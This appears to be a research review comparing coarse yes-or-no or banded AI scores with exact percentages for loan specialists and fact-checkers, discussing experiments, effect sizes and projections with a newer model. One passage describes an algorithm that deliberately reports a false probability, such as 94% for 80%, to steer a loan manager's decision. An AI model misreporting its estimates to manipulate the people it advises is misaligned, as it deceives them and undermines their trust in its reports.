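Withholding the middle scores removes more than half of the harm the pressure causes. But the gain is just under one percentage point, and it comes from an example in which the lender or court knows exactly how much pressure people feel.

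In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested several ways of giving advice. Participants in an online experiment made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with a randomly assigned recommendation algorithm. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it made better decisions than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

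Advice designed simply to recommend the best decision for each applicant did less well. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that designers should train algorithms on people's mistakes as well as on outcomes. A lender using this approach would identify the kinds of applicants its officers misjudge and make recommendations only for those applicants. It would need data on their outcomes, which is hard to get because of the selective-labels problem.

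### People who see numbers as categories

A lender that shows its officers exact scores can't be sure that they will use the detail. In *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2025) argue that people rely more on simple categories when a decision is difficult, even if they can see the exact number.

In their model, a person's response is a weighted average of what the number implies and what is typical of its category. Suppose an officer weights the two equally and divides scores into those above 50%, which average 75%, and those below, which average 25%. She treats a score of 52% as 63.5% and a score of 48% as 36.5%, so a difference of 4 points becomes 27. But she treats 72% as 73.5%, so the 20-point difference between 52% and 72% shrinks to 10. She overreacts to differences across the boundary and underreacts to differences within a category.

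Graeber and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 176,000 company earnings announcements from 1986 to 2019. News reports usually mention whether earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts, and share prices responded strongly to this but much less to the size of the difference.

The pattern was stronger for companies that are hard to value. When valuation uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, share prices were about 13% more sensitive to earnings close to the forecast, where beating or missing it matters most, and about 13% less sensitive over a wide range of results.

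Share prices could follow this pattern for other reasons. For instance, very large earnings surprises may be less likely to last. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which investors predicted how the share prices of five real companies would react to earnings news. Half the investors had to read extra, irrelevant details and answer within 40 seconds to qualify for a bonus. Their predictions depended more on whether a company had beaten the forecast and less on the margin.

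If officers treat scores this way, a two-way signal removes less useful information than it seems to, particularly when they are busy. A coloured band beside an exact score might also lead them to pay less attention to the number. But the investors read news that named familiar categories, while an officer who sees only "62%" has to supply her own. Nobody knows whether she would divide scores at 50%, at the lender's cut-off, or somewhere else.

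### Where the assumptions conflict

Dreyfuss and Hoong allow the officer and the model to share information, so their theory can describe an officer who relies on the same facts as the model. But they assume that her opinion improves smoothly with the score. An opinion that jumps at 50%, as Graeber and colleagues' model implies, violates that assumption. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow any response to the score, but their method is reliable only if shared information doesn't matter much, so it doesn't suit an officer who relies on the same facts as the model.

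The two theories are less opposed than they can look, because they cover different cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong's proof that a two-way signal always beats the exact score applies when the lender knows the officer's view. Her accuracy then jumps at the score where she switches from denying to approving, and the lender can choose a band that corrects her mistakes around that point. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky average over many people with many views. Their jumps come at different scores, so average accuracy can form a smooth, convex curve, for which exact scores are best.

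Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky describe Dreyfuss and Hoong's setting as one where people know nothing that the AI doesn't. That is true of the loan experiment, but the theory also covers loan officers who have information the model lacks. If officers have no such information, a lender that is free to automate should let the model decide instead of coarsening the score. Coarsening is then useful mainly when the law or the lender's own policy requires a person to make the decision.

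The theories also give opposite advice about borderline cases. A two-way signal gives a firm answer even when the score is 51%, which helps if officers follow the model too little. McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold that score because they assume people follow the model too much. A lender has to find out which mistake its own officers make, and this may differ between officers.

Finally, these theories assume that officers take the lender's messages at face value, or at least don't suspect it of manipulating them. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, consider what happens when officers do suspect manipulation. In one of their examples, a loan manager treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. An algorithm that had learned this could report the 80% chance as 94%, so that the manager would act as if it were 80%. Coarsening the score seems more honest than reporting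 a false one, since a band's average is true.

But a manager who realises that the algorithm's figures are meant to steer her will stop believing exact ones. Xu and Dean show that if the algorithm has a different objective from hers and both act strategically, it can credibly communicate only a range that contains the decision best suited to its objective. The message is coarse here because the manager wouldn't trust anything more precise, not because the lender has chosen bands that improve her decisions.

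## Did loan specialists decide better with a yes-or-no signal than with a percentage?

In autumn 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. About two-thirds came through LinkedIn and Indeed, and most of the others came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

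The specialists judged real applications to Home Credit, an international lender whose records show whether each borrower repaid on time. For each application, they saw eight facts: the size of the loan, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores from outside sources. They estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, then approved or denied the loan. They earned 10 cents for each correct approval or denial, on top of a fee of $16 to $40 for about an hour's work, and could also earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

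Dreyfuss and Hoong trained their model on 300,000 Home Credit applicants. In pairs of one applicant who repaid and one who did not, the model gave the one who repaid a higher score 79% of the time. It used all eight facts that the specialists saw and others from Home Credit's files. Dreyfuss and Hoong told the specialists in the instructions that the model had all the information they were shown.

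After ten practice decisions without a score, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions:

- no score
- the exact score, as a percentage
- a signal showing whether the score was above or below 30
- the same signal with a cut-off at 50
- the same signal with a cut-off at 70

The signal was either "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" or "No, this applicant's AI score is below 50". The software randomised the order of the conditions and which applications appeared in each. The specialist saw the application before the score in nine cases out of ten.

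Under the theory behind the cut-off, 50 is the best choice because both kinds of mistake were equally bad for the specialist. Cut-offs of 30 and 70 were included to test whether any yes-or-no signal would work as well.

### Accuracy and time

Specialists were right most often when the cut-off was 50. The last column of the table compares decisions about the same applications, which removes the effect of some conditions getting easier applications by chance.

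| What the specialist saw | Right decisions | Points behind the cut-off at 50 | Points behind, same applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 68% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Exact percentage | 70% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Cut-off at 30 | 69% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Cut-off at 50 | 74% | – | – |
| Cut-off at 70 | 67% | 7.2 | 5.8 |

Specialists without a score were barely more accurate than if they had approved every applicant, which would have been right 66% of the time. They were two points more accurate when they saw the percentage, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone would have been right 82% of the time.

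The cut-off at 50 therefore closed about a third of the 12-point gap between specialists with the percentage and the model alone. The applications shown with that cut-off happened to be slightly easier, and adjusting for this reduces the gain to 2.9 points, or about a quarter of the gap. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.6 points. The effect is in the opposite direction to the one Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found with fact-checkers.

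The result is weaker still among the 96 specialists who came through LinkedIn and Indeed. Dreyfuss and Hoong checked this group separately because they had needed strict screening to find real loan specialists on Prolific. The cut-off at 50 beat the percentage by 4.0 points before adjustment, but by only 1.8 points after they adjusted to compare the same applications, and chance could easily explain that difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample. That is part of the reason, but the adjusted estimate was also more than a third smaller than in the full sample.

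A larger experiment would have helped. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, had registered a plan to recruit 300 specialists, but only half that number took part. The comparison does follow the plan, which specified accuracy as the main outcome and an analysis of decisions from every round. The plan also included a check on the first round alone, before anyone could carry over habits from another condition. The cut-off at 50 did better than the percentage in all five rounds, though no single round had enough decisions to be conclusive.

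The experiment also used few applications. The regression statistics imply that all 149 specialists judged the same set of about 50, in different orders and conditions. If 33 of 50 applicants repaid and the model was right about 41 of the 50, the percentages would be exactly the 66% and 82% above. The experiment therefore measures variation among specialists better than variation among applications, and another 50 applicants might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

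Specialists were also slightly faster with the yes-or-no signal. With the cut-off at 50, they spent 42.6 seconds on each application, about three seconds (7%) less than with the percentage. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that a yes or no takes less effort to interpret. The saving could matter to a lender that processes thousands of applications, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

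### Where the signal helped

Most of the improvement was in decisions about applicants with mid-range scores. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. For the two conditions with a score, it includes only cases where the specialist gave her own estimate first, about four-fifths of the total.

| Model's score | No score | Exact percentage | Cut-off at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
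| 34–66 | 60.9 | 57.8 | 66.3 |
| 67–100 | 70.1 | 75.1 | 77.8 |

When scores were in the middle range, specialists who saw the percentage did slightly worse than those who saw no score, as the radiologists had. This fits the theory that a yes-or-no signal makes a borderline score more persuasive to people who give the model too little weight.

Specialists still did not follow the signal automatically. To see when they overrode it, Dreyfuss and Hoong compared each decision with the estimate the specialist had made before seeing the score. With the cut-off at 50, the specialists as a group tended to follow the signal when their estimate was between about 40% and 90%. When their estimate was lower, they usually denied the loan even after a "yes", and when it was higher, they usually approved the loan even after a "no".

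A specialist who had followed every signal would have been right 82% of the time. Overriding some of the signals lowered specialists' accuracy by eight percentage points on average, even with the best of the five displays.

The signal mainly reduced wrong denials. Specialists wrongly denied 15.2% of applicants when they saw the percentage and 11.7% when they saw the signal with a cut-off at 50, while wrong approvals fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%. Dreyfuss and Hoong say lenders train their staff to pick out clearly good applicants rather than clearly bad ones, which may be why specialists turned away so many borderline applicants who would have repaid.

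### What specialists chose, and what they would pay

At the end of the experiment, specialists chose what kind of help they wanted for two more decisions. Sixty-nine chose the percentage, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off they set themselves, and 35 chose no help, so more than half preferred something less detailed than the percentage. Those who wanted no help were a few years older on average, and 40% of them had never used any AI, about twice the share in the other groups.

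Dreyfuss and Hoong also asked how much of the 10-cent bonus specialists would give up for each display. Those who had chosen the signal would pay an average of 3.8 cents per decision for it. Those who had chosen the percentage would pay 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for the signal they had just turned down.

These offers are hard to interpret as a measure of the displays' value. The cut-off at 50 had raised accuracy by six points over no score, which adds 0.6 cents to the expected bonus. Even copying the model every time would have added only about 1.4 cents. Specialists may have been paying to avoid effort, or they may have expected the signal to help far more than it did.

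Their choice of cut-off supports the same conclusion. Many of those who wanted a signal asked for a cut-off above 50, although the cut-off at 70 had produced the least accurate decisions of the five conditions. Specialists also didn't reliably choose the kind of display that had worked best for them. Among those who had scored highest with one of the three signals, half asked for the percentage and 31% for a signal. But ten decisions per condition are too few to show which display suits a person, so many of these "best" displays probably came out ahead by chance.

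### Men, women and experience

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that men benefited much more than women from the signal, and less experienced specialists benefited more than experienced ones. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained from seeing the signal with a cut-off at 50 instead of the percentage, with and without the adjustment for differences between applications.

| Group | Gain, same applications | Gain, simple averages |
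|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Women | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Less experienced | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| More experienced | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The difference between men and women in the adjusted figures reverses in the simple averages, which also leave out about a fifth of the decisions. The adjusted figures are preferable in principle, but even their differences between groups could be due to chance. On this evidence, a lender would have no good reason to choose a display based on a specialist's sex or experience.

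The comparison with no score gives firmer evidence of a difference by sex. After adjustment, the signal improved men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. The simple averages also show a larger gain for men (9.8 points versus 5.2). Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to men being more willing to rely on AI. They add that, without a score, men and women were equally accurate, at 64% to 65%, while less experienced specialists were eight points less accurate than experienced ones.

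The simple averages don't support either statement. Without a score, women were right 69.7% of the time and men 65.3%, while experienced specialists were ahead by only one point. The figures Dreyfuss and Hoong quote seem to come from the constant term of the adjusted regression, which describes accuracy on one arbitrary reference application, not all of them. If women did start ahead, they had less to gain from the signal, and we may not need a difference in attitudes to AI to explain the result.

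### What caused the improvement?

The model used everything the specialists knew about an applicant. Dreyfuss and Hoong confirmed that a specialist's own estimate did not help predict repayment once the score was known. A specialist's best policy was therefore to approve every applicant who scored above 50% and deny the rest.

The signal with a cut-off at 50 follows exactly that policy. It discards no information that anyone in the experiment could have used, so the experiment measures the benefit of coarsening where it had no downside. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people also have information that the model lacks, such as an interview with the applicant.

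The paper argues that its setting is realistic. Models increasingly have access to whatever an underwriter sees, but American fair-lending law and the risk of lawsuits discourage lenders from letting a model alone decide on mortgages. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, has software that sorts applications into a few categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer", but the lender must still check the documents and take responsibility for the loan. This is a fair reason to study how best to show a score to the person making the final decision. The specialists still weren't useful as judges of repayment, since they did worse than the model with every display.

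The poor results with cut-offs of 30 and 70 show that a yes-or-no signal doesn't help at every cut-off. But they don't show that the cut-off of 50 worked by correcting a bias. An unbiased person who always followed the signal would also do best at 50, because only that cut-off matched the experiment's payment rule.

Specialists who saw a percentage had to apply the payment rule themselves, and some may have failed to do so. But most specialists consistently approved loans when their own final estimate of the chance of repayment was above 50% and denied them when it was below. This suggests that they understood the rule but misjudged the chance of repayment. However, they gave the estimate and the decision on the same screen, so they could have adjusted one to fit the other.

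The wording may also have mattered. A specialist choosing between "approve" and "deny" could easily read "yes" as advice to approve, whereas "62%" contains no such word. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the signal as a recommendation. Specialists evidently understood that the cut-off changed what the message meant, because they approved more applicants after a "yes" with a cut-off of 70 than after a "yes" with a cut-off of 30, and the same was true after a "no". So they weren't blindly obeying the word "yes", but they could still have found it more persuasive than a number.

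The conditions also differed in what specialists could look up about the model. Specialists with a signal could see how often it was right for applicants who repaid and for those who did not, while specialists with the percentage could see the average score of each kind of applicant. The accuracy rates are easier to use, and they might have persuaded some specialists to trust the model more.

A further condition could separate these explanations by showing specialists both the percentage and the advice, as in "62%. Yes, this score is above 50", with the same information about accuracy. If they did as well with this as with the signal alone, hiding the exact score would be unnecessary. If they did worse, seeing the exact score would be making their decisions worse.

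Some evidence from the experiment supports the idea that coarsening corrects a bias. Dreyfuss and Hoong gave the specialists a puzzle about defective bicycles twice, once with a human inspector and once with an equally accurate AI, to see who trusted the AI less. Specialists who gave the AI relatively little weight were 4.4 points more accurate with the cut-off at 50 than with the percentage. The rest were 2.7 points less accurate with the cut-off, though chance could explain that loss. We would expect this pattern if the signal makes borderline scores more persuasive to sceptics. But sceptics might also be the people whom advice helps most, and Dreyfuss and Hoong examined ten characteristics, including this one, so some differences would probably have appeared by chance. Answers to a similar puzzle, which tested whether people count the same evidence twice, did not predict who gained from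 the signal.

### Hypothetical decisions and missing borrowers

Nobody received or lost a loan because of the experiment. A specialist risked 10 cents on each decision, spent less than a minute on it, and could not phone the applicant or ask for a payslip. At work, she might have to defend a bad loan to her manager, which could make her follow the model more closely or look harder for reasons to disagree with it.

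Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that the results should be taken seriously because the applications were real, the outcomes were known, and the participants had done this kind of work for years and were paid for being right. They accept that the experiment differed from the mortgage business in one important way. A lender can resell a mortgage more easily if an automated system has approved it, so underwriters have a reason to follow the system that is unrelated to whether the borrower will repay. The experiment removed that incentive, which makes the results easier to interpret but the task less like an underwriter's job.

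The payment rule was also simpler than a real lender's. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would need a higher cut-off, so some applicants who will probably repay would get a "no". People might respond differently to a signal like that.

The data also leave out everyone whom Home Credit rejected, a problem known as selective labels. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that they trained the model and tested the specialists on the same kind of applicants, so the missing ones can't have distorted the scores in the experiment. The comparison between displays would mislead a lender only if including rejected applicants changed how specialists respond to a percentage relative to a yes-or-no signal. They consider this possible but unlikely, and point out that a lender could reweight its data to account for the applicants it had rejected.

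The reply holds for the experiment, but it is less convincing as a prediction about all of a lender's applicants. The signal's advantage was more than eight points for scores between 34 and 66 and about three points elsewhere, so the average gain would probably be smaller in a pool with more very weak applicants, even if specialists responded to each applicant as they did here. Reweighting could correct for this difference in scores, but not for reasons for rejection that Home Credit never recorded.

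### A different cut-off for each specialist

Since specialists varied in how they used the signal, Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated what would happen if each of them had her own cut-off. In their model, a specialist approves a loan if

α + r + βm + noise ≥ 0,

where r is her own estimate, m is the message about the score, α is her general leniency, and β is the weight she gives the message. They estimated α and β for every specialist with each display, then simulated her decisions on 1,000 new applications.

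In the simulation, 55% of specialists kept the cut-off of 50, another 30% were given a cut-off of 70, and the remaining 15% were given one of 30. Predicted accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than with a cut-off of 50 for everyone.

That gain is a prediction, and no specialist in the experiment worked with a cut-off chosen for her. Dreyfuss and Hoong had fewer than ten usable decisions per person for each display. With so few, some people will seem to do best with the cut-off at 70 because they happened to get easy applications there. The estimation method allows for this by pulling each person's figures towards those of similar specialists, but how well that works depends on whether the model describes people's decisions correctly. It would be surprising, though possible, for almost a third of specialists to do best with the cut-off that was worst on average.

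A second experiment was supposed to test the prediction. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a plan to recruit 200 to 300 specialists and observe each one with five displays. In a second stage, a random half would get personal cut-offs, a quarter would get the cut-off at 50, and a quarter would get whichever display had worked best on average in the first stage. The last group makes the test demanding, because personal cut-offs would have to beat the best single display that a lender could choose for everyone from the same data.

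The experiment was planned to end on June 14, 2025, but its registry entry still lists it as ongoing and contains no results. The July 2025 paper describes the two-stage experiment as under way. A 2026 abstract on Dreyfuss's website covers only the first experiment and no longer mentions personal cut-offs, which earlier abstracts had presented as a way to improve decisions further. Researchers drop material from abstracts for many reasons, so this doesn't mean that the second experiment failed. However, no published results test the 2.5-point gain.

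## Did three bands serve fact-checkers as well as an exact percentage?

The loan specialists had nothing to add to the model's score, so hiding part of it did them no harm. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran a larger experiment in which people could look up information the model might not have. In July 2024, they had 1,501 American adults each judge whether 30 statements were true or false, for a total of 45,030 decisions. In September, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, using five different arrangements.

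The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. Other annotators labelled each claim true or false. Agarwal and colleagues removed unsuitable statements, leaving 41,969, of which 65.4% were true. The model was GPT-4o, then a leading language model, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false", and calibrated the result.

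Participants saw a statement, the score and a link to a Google search on the subject. They used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They earned 35 cents for each right answer and could also win $20 in a lottery, with better odds for more accurate probabilities. After each statement, they learned whether it was true.

### Where people beat the model

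Everyone in the first stage saw the exact score. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the model alone (73.3%), but they were right about different statements. When the score was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the model could do no better than chance. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the model.

These results estimate V(x), the share of decisions people get right when they see a calibrated score of x. The estimated curve was roughly convex, so exact scores should do at least as well as any set of bands. But the curve was close to three joined straight lines, so three well-chosen bands should lose very little accuracy.

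The best three bands were 0 to 39%, 40% to 67%, and 68% to 100%. Agarwal and colleagues call this the "stoplight" policy, though participants saw the average score in the band (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than a colour.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered the three-band display as a change to their plan between the first and second stages. They expected the bands to perform about as well as the exact score, and added them mainly as a harder test of whether V(x) could predict how people would respond to a new display.

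### Predictions and results

The table compares the share of right decisions that the researchers predicted from the first stage with what they measured in the second.

| Arrangement | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People see no score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see one of three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Model alone | 73.3% | – |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
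| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Three bands worked as well as the exact score. The bands were ahead by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. People spent about 45 seconds on each statement with either display.

Participants used all five arrangements in random order, so they may have carried habits from one to the next. We can avoid this by comparing only the first arrangement each person used. In that comparison, people were right 74.3% of the time with bands and 72.1% with the exact score. Only about 400 people started with each arrangement, so chance could explain the gap, but we see no sign here that the bands made people less accurate.

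All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The last two were the closest, but they were also the easiest to get right, because the model decides around half of the cases under those policies and the researchers used the same calculated accuracy for those cases in both columns.

A better test is how accurate people were within each band. The first stage predicted that they would be right 73% of the time when they saw 24%, and 79% of the time when they saw 81%. They were actually right 73% and 78% of the time. If the researchers had assumed that seeing a score made no difference to accuracy on these statements, they would have predicted 61% and 74%.

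The prediction was furthest off for people who saw no score. They did better than expected, probably because the statements the model was confident about were also slightly easier for people, which V(x) doesn't account for. As a result, seeing the exact score raised accuracy by 3.4 points instead of the predicted 6.2.

People who saw the exact score for every statement did better than people without a score but slightly worse than the model alone. When the model decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest with the score, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the model's, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. So people did have information that the score lacked, but it improved the results only when they left the confident cases to the model.

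In the three-band display, people who saw 57% were judging the same kinds of statements, with the same message, as people who received only the doubtful cases and no individual scores. The two arrangements differ only in who decides the other statements, and letting people decide those too lowered overall accuracy from 74.7% to 72.5%.

Showing people the exact score for the doubtful cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Leaving it out also saved some time, because the best policy without a score sends fewer statements to people. People spent 16 seconds per statement under that policy and 20 seconds when they saw the score, averaged over all statements, including those the model decided.

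### Too much trust in their own evidence

People can depart from a score too often because they distrust the model or because they overrate their own evidence. Their decisions may look the same in both cases, but the participants' stated probabilities give some evidence of which it was. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. People who said they had not used any outside source were especially overconfident.

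Agarwal and colleagues estimated the size of each error in three steps:

1. They used the answers of people who saw no score to work out how much a person's own evidence was worth, given the effort that person had made.
2. They assumed that people who saw a score and made the same effort had equally good evidence.
3. They compared the probabilities that people stated after seeing a score with the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

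If people had used both their own evidence and the model perfectly, accuracy would have risen by 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their response to the model by 0.1.

In a simpler version of the calculation, a correct user would give their own evidence and the score a weight of 1 each. Participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the score a weight of 0.8. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's search favours "true" by 3 to 1, and the model independently favours "false" by 5 to 1. The correct odds of "true" are 3 to 5, so the participant should answer "false". With weights of 1.6 and 0.8, the odds become about 1.6 to 1, and the participant answers "true". Raising only the score's weight to 1 still leaves odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of "true". Lowering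 only the weight of the participant's own evidence to 1 changes the answer to "false".

The estimate wasn't part of the registered plan, and it assumes that everybody combines the two sources in the same way. It also assumes that time spent, clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources capture all the ways a score might affect people's effort.

If the estimate is right, telling people the model is reliable would help little, because they already gave its score nearly the right weight. They would need to learn how often their own confident answers were wrong. That may be difficult, since participants learned the truth after every statement and their accuracy barely improved with practice.

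The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem. They gave their own reading of an X-ray a weight of 0.87 and the model's score only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves, though two experiments with different tasks and models can't establish this.

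Seeing a score also reduced effort. With the exact score, people used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% without it, and spent about four seconds less on each statement. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 100% than when it was 50%.

Showing three bands instead of an exact percentage had little effect on the quality of fact-checkers' own evidence. The estimated chance that their evidence would point to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements that scored below 25%. The three bands didn't make people work harder, as a vaguer score in theory might.

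### Why might the loan experiment have come out differently?

Dreyfuss and Hoong found that a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off at 50 helped loan specialists more than an exact percentage did. Their experiment differed from the fact-checking one in many ways.

| | Loan experiment | Fact-checking, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 loan specialists | 2,000 members of the public |
| Residual information | None that the researchers could detect | Some, probably from web searches |
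| Overlap with the model | The model had every fact the specialists saw | Weak correlation between people's answers and the score |
| Coarse display | Two categories | Three bands |
| Message | "Yes" or "No", with the cut-off | The band's average, as a percentage |
| People with no score | 68% right | 68.9% right |
| People with the exact score | 70% right | 72.3% right |
| People with the coarse score | 74% right | 72.5% right |
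| Model alone | 82% right | 73.3% right |

The results conflict less than they seem to. After adjustment for differences between applications, the loan specialists gained 2.9 points from the coarse signal and the fact-checkers gained 0.2. Both estimates are uncertain, and the difference between them could be due to chance, though only barely.

The fact-checkers also had much less to gain. Loan specialists who saw the exact score were 12 points less accurate than the model alone, and before that adjustment the yes-or-no signal closed about a third of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a computer combining the fact-checkers' answers with the score in the best way would have been right 75.3% of the time, only two points above the fact-checkers' own accuracy with the exact score across both stages. Closing a third of this gap would add about 0.7 points, but the second stage could reliably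 detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more. Coarsening might therefore have closed the same share of the gap without producing a detectable improvement.

If the difference is real, residual information is a likely reason for it. The loan specialists would have been most accurate if they had always followed the model, so anything that made them agree with it more often also made them more accurate. The fact-checkers were right 62% of the time when the score was 50%, so a signal that made them follow the model at a score of 51% would have replaced a useful judgement with one close to chance.

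Agarwal and colleagues used the fact-checking data to calculate which display would make people agree with the model most often, whether or not it was right. They found that it was a two-way signal that divides scores at just over 50%, much like the best one in the loan experiment. Loan specialists and fact-checkers may therefore have responded to scores in similar ways, even if more agreement was good for only one of the groups. The fact-checking result is a prediction, however, because the researchers never showed fact-checkers a two-way signal.

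The position of the bands may matter as much as their number. The loan specialists' signal turned every borderline score into a clear yes or no, and it prevented wrong denials especially when their own estimates were in the uncertain range from 34 to 66. The fact-checkers' middle band covered scores from 40% to 67%, on both sides of 50%. When a statement was borderline, seeing 57% helped a participant no more than the exact score would have.

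Overlap between people's information and the model's could also have contributed. In fact-checking, the correlation between people's own assessments and the model's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The loan specialists were reading facts that the model had already used, so they had more opportunity to count the same evidence twice. The method behind the fact-checking policies is unreliable when this much information is shared, so it might have recommended the wrong display for the loan specialists.

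Wording is another possible cause, since the fact-checkers saw only percentages. Their results don't show how people would respond to "yes" and "no", or to red, yellow and green labels.

The effect of expertise is harder to assess because neither experiment included both professionals and amateurs. The loan specialists had far more experience of their task, but without a score, neither group did much better than someone who always approved or always answered "true". If professionals distrust models and amateurs overrate themselves, both will depart from a score too often, and a coarser score could help either group. Experience might still affect how people respond to a yes-or-no signal.

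### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could test most of these explanations with one group of loan specialists. Half of them would receive a useful fact that the model lacks, such as a note from an interview with the applicant. Within each half, the researcher would randomise whether specialists saw an exact score, two categories divided at 50%, or three bands with the middle one spanning 50%. Of the specialists shown two categories, some would see "yes" or "no" and others would see the category's average as a percentage.

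If residual information explains the different results, the two-way signal should lose much of its advantage among specialists who have the interview note. If the position of the bands explains them, the three bands should do no better than the exact score even without the note. If the wording explains them, the two-way signal's advantage should disappear when specialists see the average instead of "yes" or "no".

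The researcher could test the effect of overlap by hiding some of the facts that the model used. This would reduce overlap without giving the specialists any residual information. The researcher could also test the effect of expertise by giving the same tasks to members of the public.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the two-way signal helps specialists without the note three points more than specialists with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require roughly 7,300 decisions for each combination of display and note, even if every decision were independent. The first loan experiment had 1,490 decisions for each display.

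Dreyfuss and Hoong's plans cover parts of this. One set of experiments gives people private information. The materials for the second loan experiment include three-band displays, with cut-offs at either 30 and 50 or 50 and 70. Both displays have a boundary at 50, unlike the fact-checkers' bands. If these displays do better than the exact score, that would suggest that a boundary at the point where the decision changes matters more than the number of bands. Dreyfuss and Hoong have not published results from either the private-information experiments or the second loan experiment.

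The second loan experiment should also show whether personal cut-offs help. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of choosing separate bands for different groups of fact-checkers, such as those who made more or less effort. The predicted gain was at most half a point for any group. But they divided people only into halves, so cut-offs for each individual might do better.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model

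Because GPT-4o is now an old model, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They obtained new scores for 5,000 of the statements and combined them with the V(x) curve from the first stage. In the table, "the best division" means that the model decides the confident cases and people decide the rest using the exact score.

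| Model | Model alone | People decide every case with the exact score | Best division | Share of cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add only 0.4 points to overall accuracy, down from 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Sol's scores for most of these statements are near the edges of the range from 33% to 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the model. Out of 1,000 statements, people would check 139 and add about four right answers. At the average of 47 seconds per statement, this would take them almost two hours.

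Giving people the final decision on every statement would now lower accuracy. With Sol's exact score, they would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 percentage points below Sol alone.

No one in the experiment saw Sol's scores. The calculation assumes that a person who sees 57% from Sol would be right as often as a participant who saw 57% from GPT-4o in 2024. This would be false if people trust newer models more or less than they trusted GPT-4o. It could also be false because Sol's scores are uncertain for different statements than GPT-4o's were. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains much of what they added. If Sol has already searched the web and its score is still uncertain, a person who runs a similar search may learn nothing new, so even 0.4 points could be too high.

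Sol's scores may also understate its ability. The researchers had read GPT-4o's probabilities from the model's word probabilities, but they couldn't do this with Sol, so they had to ask it to state a probability. Sol often gave rounded numbers. When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability too, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%.

Some of Sol's apparent mistakes were errors in the database. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. On the other hand, Sol might have found some of the database's answers online, although the researchers think Sol's many remaining errors make this less likely.

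They could check the calculation by repeating the first stage with Sol's scores. For the best division, they would need people to judge only the statements that Sol scores between about 33% and 69%, though they would also need some judgments outside that range to find out whether its limits had moved.

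## Do shortlists and adjusted confidence levels help more than raw probabilities?

Showing bands instead of exact scores hides detail but doesn't change the model's estimates. A lender could instead adjust the percentages to fit better with what the loan officer already thinks, or replace them with a shortlist of likely answers. Researchers have tested both approaches with people, mostly in card games and image labelling.

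### When a calibrated score misleads

Suppose some applicants are fraudsters who prepare convincing paperwork and a convincing interview. A model scores 100 applicants at 40% and another 100 at 60%, and a loan officer interviews them all.

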